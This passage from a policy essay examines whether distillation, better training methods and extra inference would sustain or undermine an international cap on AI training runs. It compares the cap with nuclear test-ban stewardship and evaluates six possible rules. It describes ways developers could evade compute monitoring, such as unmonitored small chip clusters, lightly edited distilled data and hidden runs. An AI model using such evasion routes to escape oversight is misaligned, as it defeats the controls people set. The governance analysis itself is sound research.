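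American companies blame much of this on distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to train their own. OpenAI told Congress the same month that Chinese companies now combine generated data with large-scale cleaning and further training, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. In September, OpenAI reported in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that it had stopped an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning, from which a student model can learn much more than from a final answer.

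Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, claim in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that distillation has significantly shortened Chinese development times and reduced training costs. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), they also claim that the Chinese company Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 only in late April, so if the agencies are right, rivals can train on a new model's outputs within a few months of its release.

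*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that China rejects the accusations. It also cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines trained a model on outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The companies making the accusations have a commercial interest in tighter rules, and their published figures measure how much data rivals took, not how much the rivals' models improved.

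The four-month lag does not measure the effect of distillation either, because Chinese developers also do their own research, copy published methods and carry out large training runs. Lambert thinks that Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, probably came out too late to influence Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 as a teacher. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and Raoof and colleagues found the same in their experiments.

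The lag also doesn't show how quickly developers would catch up under a cap. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, almost six times the draft treaty's limit. Developers who had to stay below that limit would need better methods or an older model to build on. But the lag has stayed this short while the leading companies kept improving their models. Under a ban, the followers would be trying to match a fixed set of models, which they could go on distilling for years.

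## Would compute-light methods sustain a training-run ban or hollow it out?

Compute-light methods would probably help a ban meant to slow AI development, but they would gradually defeat one meant to stop it at today's level, unless the ban also limited research. The two sides therefore disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what a ban is for.

### The case that they sustain it

A company that can still improve its products has less reason to break a ban or lobby against it. Barnett lists society's growing dependence on AI among the developments that could make restraint politically impossible, so he wants a ban to leave existing models running. Scher and colleagues use the permitted work to encourage states to join their draft treaty. Members may keep buying and running AI chips under supervision, while exporters would normally refuse to sell chips to states that stay out.

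Distillation and light retraining make the work permitted under a ban more valuable. A company can use them to cut the cost of serving customers, adapt a model to a new language or trade, and correct some of its faults. The company's engineers keep training models, so they retain most of the skills needed to resume large runs. Safety researchers can train many small models with deliberate flaws and study how the flaws arise. The nuclear record gives some support to the argument that valuable permitted work helps sustain a ban, since stewardship kept the American weapons laboratories from campaigning against the testing halt. Fear of other countries' tests probably did more to keep the halt in place.

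Some of these methods also raise the rewards of cheating, which weakens the argument. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company would earn 60 a year lawfully and 150 by secretly training a larger model, a gain of 90 from cheating. Distillation might raise its lawful earnings to 100 but add nothing to the larger model, which has no stronger teacher to learn from, so the gain would fall to 50. A better architecture might also raise lawful earnings to 100 but raise earnings from the larger model to 230, so the gain would rise to 130. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the Transformer helps most in large runs suggests that some real improvements are of this kind. The case that these methods would help sustain a ban is therefore stronger for distillation and light retraining than for new training methods.

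### The case that they hollow it out

According to Barnett, a cap on compute works only if dangerous models need large, monitored groups of chips and models trained below the cap are harmless. Compute-light methods make both conditions less likely to hold.

The draft treaty leaves groups of 16 H100 chips unmonitored, and one such group could reach half the treaty's cap on training compute in a year. Once better methods bring the compute needed for a dangerous capability down to the cap, it has to halve only once more before an unmonitored group could train that capability in a year. If efficiency improves threefold a year, that halving would take less than eight months. Distillation already fits easily on 16 chips, which could fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter student model on DeepSeek-R1's answers in about 14 hours.

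The damage from continued algorithmic progress would also be almost impossible to reverse, according to Barnett, because nobody can make researchers everywhere forget a published method. He considers a failure of chip monitoring reversible, since inspectors can find the flaw and tighten the controls.

Progress under a ban could also build up and arrive all at once. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple models of what happens when a developer resumes large runs after a pause. In one, progress restarts at the old rate, so a four-year pause leaves the developer four years behind. In the other, the developer jumps to where it would have been without the pause. The real outcome lies somewhere between the two, and compute-light methods push it towards the jump, because developers could apply several years of small-run discoveries in their first large run. This effect depends on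 whether discoveries made with little compute still work at large scale, one of the questions behind *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). An older essay, *AI pause will likely backfire*, treats such jumps as the main danger of a pause, since people would have little time to examine a new model before a much stronger one followed.

This view is well supported on the direction of change but not on its timing. For a ban to fail, compute-light methods must reach the capability it aims to prevent, and nobody knows how much compute that capability needs. Distillation cannot produce it until some model already has it. If a ban begins before any model is dangerous, developers would have to develop the capability using new methods and capped compute, and progress would be slower than before. Barnett accepts that nobody can say in advance where the point of no return lies.

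### Slowing, stopping or watching

The third position is that the answer depends on the aim. Weapons laboratories used the same equipment to preserve old warheads and to advance new ones, and compute-light methods can similarly maintain existing AI systems or advance new ones. They also spread existing capabilities to more people, which mattered less in stewardship.

| Method | What it mainly does | If the aim is to slow development | If the aim is to stop it | If the aim is to keep it visible |
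|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light retraining on new data | Preserves a model's usefulness | Helps the ban last | Little harm | Little harm |
| Distillation | Spreads a known capability | Helps, but followers catch up | Leaves the best models unchanged | Harms, because it fits on unmonitored chips |
| Training on a model's own checked answers | Advances programming and mathematics | Some loss of delay | Harms | Harms in small runs |
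| Better training methods | Advance all abilities | Reduce the delay | Defeat the ban in time | Defeat it in time |
| Extra inference | Preserves everyday uses, advances a few hard tasks | Helps | Harms on those tasks | Little harm, because heavy use needs large data centres |

A government that wants time to prepare could accept the effects in the first column. By Ho and colleagues' figures, the best models would still improve with fixed compute, but at about half the usual speed, a substantial delay. If a government regards any further advance as too dangerous, it would have to restrict better training methods directly.

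Keeping development visible is a different requirement. Heavy inference meets it better than distillation, although distillation adds nothing to the best models.

The conditional position has a weakness, because the aims of a ban are harder to separate than the table suggests. Barnett argues that a government needs largely the same machinery to slow or steer AI development as to halt it. If training moves to hidden chips, even a government that wants only to slow development loses its means of doing so. Compute-light methods would therefore threaten a modest ban too, but later than a strict one. The parties could also sign the same cap with different aims, as happened with the test ban, whose members still disagree about whether it should end explosions or end the improvement of weapons.

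### Trying out the result

Warhead designers under the test ban cannot try out a finished design, so they have had to cover each untested change with extra margin or avoid making it. An AI developer under a cap can run a finished model the same day, so adopting a better training method requires neither precaution. If the new model scores higher than the old one, nobody needs a record of large runs from before the ban to trust the result.

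The closest nuclear parallel to a model trained under a cap is a weapon part that engineers could still test fully, such as the guided tail of the B61-12 bomb, rather than a new primary. A training-run ban would therefore lack the limit on testing that held back weapons designers most, and permitted work would advance AI further than stewardship has advanced warheads.

This difference has limits, because it is much harder to show that a model will never do something harmful than to show in a trial that it can solve a problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the science of evaluating models as still in its early stages. Developers would gain confidence in a new model's abilities faster than in its safety. That would slow a cautious company, but many customers, unlike an armed force with its warheads, accept a product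 that sometimes fails.

Developers can also test only models that already exist, so anyone planning a run far above the cap, whether in secret or after the ban ended, would have to predict from smaller runs whether the methods would still work. The designers of the first NIF capsules were in a similar position. An old record does matter in that situation, and the companies that made the largest runs before the ban would have the best one. But the need to predict would constrain AI developers less than it constrains weapons designers, because a company whose run failed could correct the mistake and try again.

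Evaluators can give an AI model the same tests its developer does, so rules for AI can be based on measured capability. Such rules were never possible for warheads, because no inspector could have measured a warhead's yield under the test ban without exploding it.

### Six possible rules

A ban could respond to compute-light methods in several ways. The table gives an estimate of how well each rule would reach each method.

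| Rule | Better training methods | Distillation | Extra inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the teacher's compute | No | Yes, if inspectors can trace the data | No |
| Lower the cap over time | Yes, until the cap falls below what inspectors can watch | Barely | No |
| Limit research on algorithms | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Act on measured capability | Yes, for models that evaluators can reach | Yes, for the same models | Yes, if the tests allow extra computing |
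| Limit inference | No | Partly, because the teacher has to run | Yes |
| Fund permitted work | Indirectly, by employing researchers elsewhere | No | No |

#### Counting the teacher's compute

Aguirre would add the teacher's training compute to the student's. A student trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on answers from a teacher trained with 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP would exceed his cap of 10²⁷, although neither run does so alone. He applies the rule to each model in the chain, back to the point where a person significantly changed the data.

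The European Union's AI Act takes a milder approach. *Training Compute Thresholds* reports that the Act's explanatory text counts the compute used to generate synthetic data toward a model's training compute, along with pre-training and fine-tuning. This adds very little for distillation, because generating the 4 billion tokens needed to distil DeepSeek-R1 would take roughly 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of what R1 took to train.

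Aguirre's version would close the loophole in principle, but at a low cap it would also forbid many harmless models. Under the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, for example, it would bar anyone from using R1 to teach a phone-sized model to summarise text. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends counting only pre-training, because downstream developers fine-tune the same model many times and recalculating the total each time would be impractical.

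The main objection is that a model's answers look like any other text. Anyone can run an open teacher model privately, and a company could pay people to edit the answers lightly and then claim that the chain had ended. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on compute figures that companies report themselves. None has an independent technical way to check whether a developer has used distillation to get round a threshold. Inspectors under the draft treaty would see all the training data for runs above 10²² FLOP and could refuse a run that depended on a stronger model's answers, but most distillation falls below that level.

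#### Lowering the cap

Aguirre would let an international agency lower the cap to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if developers could show that larger models were safe. The draft treaty has a faster procedure, which lets the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. Since the council decides by consensus and would begin with only the United States and China, either country could make a lower cap expire by withholding approval.

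To hold capability constant, the cap has to fall as fast as efficiency improves. If efficiency triples each year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 10²² in four years, and it would then restrict many universities and small companies. *Training Compute Thresholds* gives this growing burden on smaller developers as a reason to raise a threshold over time, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower it.

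A cap is also of little use if it is too low for inspectors to monitor. If 16 unmonitored chips are a tolerable risk today, then at the threefold rate the tolerable number falls to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues expect groups of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find already. Lowering the cap would therefore help for a few years, after which governments would have to monitor individual chips, which cost about $30,000 each in 2025.

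#### Limiting research

Scher and colleagues would limit research partly because training methods improve steadily and partly because a single invention can match years of that progress. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold. A wholly different approach to AI might need few chips from the start.

The proposed technical body would divide restricted research into monitored and prohibited work. States would have to stop people from funding, publishing or even teaching the prohibited kind. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. These rules would clearly limit scientific freedom, and American courts might not allow them. In 1979 the U.S. government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an account of how the hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether such secrecy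 is constitutional.

The main objection is that the limits may be impossible to verify. The draft relies on interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, and American and Chinese auditors inside the riskiest organisations. In its favour, Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to the forbidden research, and Barnett adds that a government would struggle to recruit the best of them in secret. Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programmes would probably work and have strong precedents. Inspectors would also examine the code of medium-sized runs, where an unfamiliar method would be evidence of prohibited research.

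But small research projects leave few traces. Researchers need some compute for experiments, as Barnett (2025) stresses, yet most of the inventions he listed needed less compute than the draft lets anyone use without permission. States may also refuse to open classified programmes, and interviews would not uncover research done by AI systems. Inspectors could probably detect a large programme but could not rule out a small one, which might be enough to find a valuable method.

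Unverifiable limits could still slow progress. Most researchers want legal, well-paid work and recognition, so a rule that ended funding and publication would stop much of the field even if no one were caught breaking it. Scientists have also accepted restraint before. A 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, led to voluntary guidelines on recombinant DNA that ruled out certain dangerous experiments. But incomplete verification is a serious defect in a ban that aims to stop development, because each state would have to trust that its rivals had no secret programme.

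#### Acting on measured capability

A rule based on what a model can do applies however the developer trained it. Amodei favours such thresholds, and Aguirre combines them with his caps. Aguirre sorts models by their autonomy, generality and intelligence. The developer of a model strong in two of these would register it before training and submit a safety case before release. A safety case is a structured argument that the risk of major harm is below a set level. A model strong in all three would need official approval before training began.

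Developers would have to pay for audits and might find that a finished model is too capable to release. Aguirre's highest level requires approval before training, when there is no model to test, but if evaluators discover a dangerous ability afterwards, the developer already has the model. Barnett notes that the parameters of the best open models take up only about a terabyte, and that nobody can prove to another state that every copy is gone. Testing partly trained copies, which the draft treaty would allow, reduces the risk of discovering a dangerous ability too late, but one could still appear between tests.

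Evaluators also have to know that the model they test is the one being released. Scher and Thiergart suggest running both the test and the released product inside a protected area of the chip that accepts only software both sides have approved. They doubt that today's chips could withstand an attack by a determined government. A model trained on a few hidden chips would never reach the evaluators, so a capability rule still needs a compute rule to find the models.

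#### Limiting inference

Besides his cap on speed, Aguirre suggests chips licensed for a limited number of operations, so that a regulator could switch a system off by not renewing the licence. Barnett would monitor inference if a dangerous model already existed, and the inference-only chips proposed in October 2026 could restrict it further.

These limits would reduce the benefit of the permitted work, which is the main reason for companies and states to accept a ban. A speed cap as high as Aguirre's would affect only enormous systems. It would therefore impose little burden, but it would leave most extra inference unrestricted, since a dangerous model might run on a few chips.

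The hardware is not ready either. Ansari estimates from earlier work that chips with built-in meters would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. The total is five and a half to eight years, but at the threefold rate a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would protect against today's largest runs for less than six years. Scher and Thiergart, however, think engineers could develop and test one design, a secure processor attached to existing chips, in under two years.

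They also suggest a simpler way to separate training from inference. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of perhaps 128 chips and limit the connections between groups to enough bandwidth for text but too little for large-scale training. This would have almost no effect on distillation, because the teacher's answers are text and a single group of 128 H100s could perform 10²² FLOP in less than a day.

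#### Paying for permitted work

None of these proposals includes a funded programme on the scale of stewardship. Scher and colleagues come closest. Their precedent for helping researchers who lose their jobs to a ban is a centre established in 1994 to keep Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. An AI programme could pay these researchers to study the safety of existing models, build narrow scientific tools and design better tests.

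The cost might be manageable. Assuming each researcher cost $500,000 a year in pay and computing, 10,000 researchers would cost $5 billion a year, roughly what the planners of stockpile stewardship expected to spend annually. A programme of this size could not compensate investors, whose losses would be much larger.

The main objection is that preserving skills also preserves the ability to resume testing. The American laboratories eventually turned their stewardship programme towards new warheads. AI researchers could make a similar shift more easily, because work on a model's safety often teaches them how to make it more capable.

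Giving researchers verification work could reduce this risk. Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as meters built into chips and mathematical proof of how a developer trained a model, are the least mature. Scher and Thiergart want work on several of them to begin early. Researchers paid to develop these tools would keep many of their skills and make the ban easier to verify. Subcritical experiments also preserved American skills, but they made other governments more suspicious.
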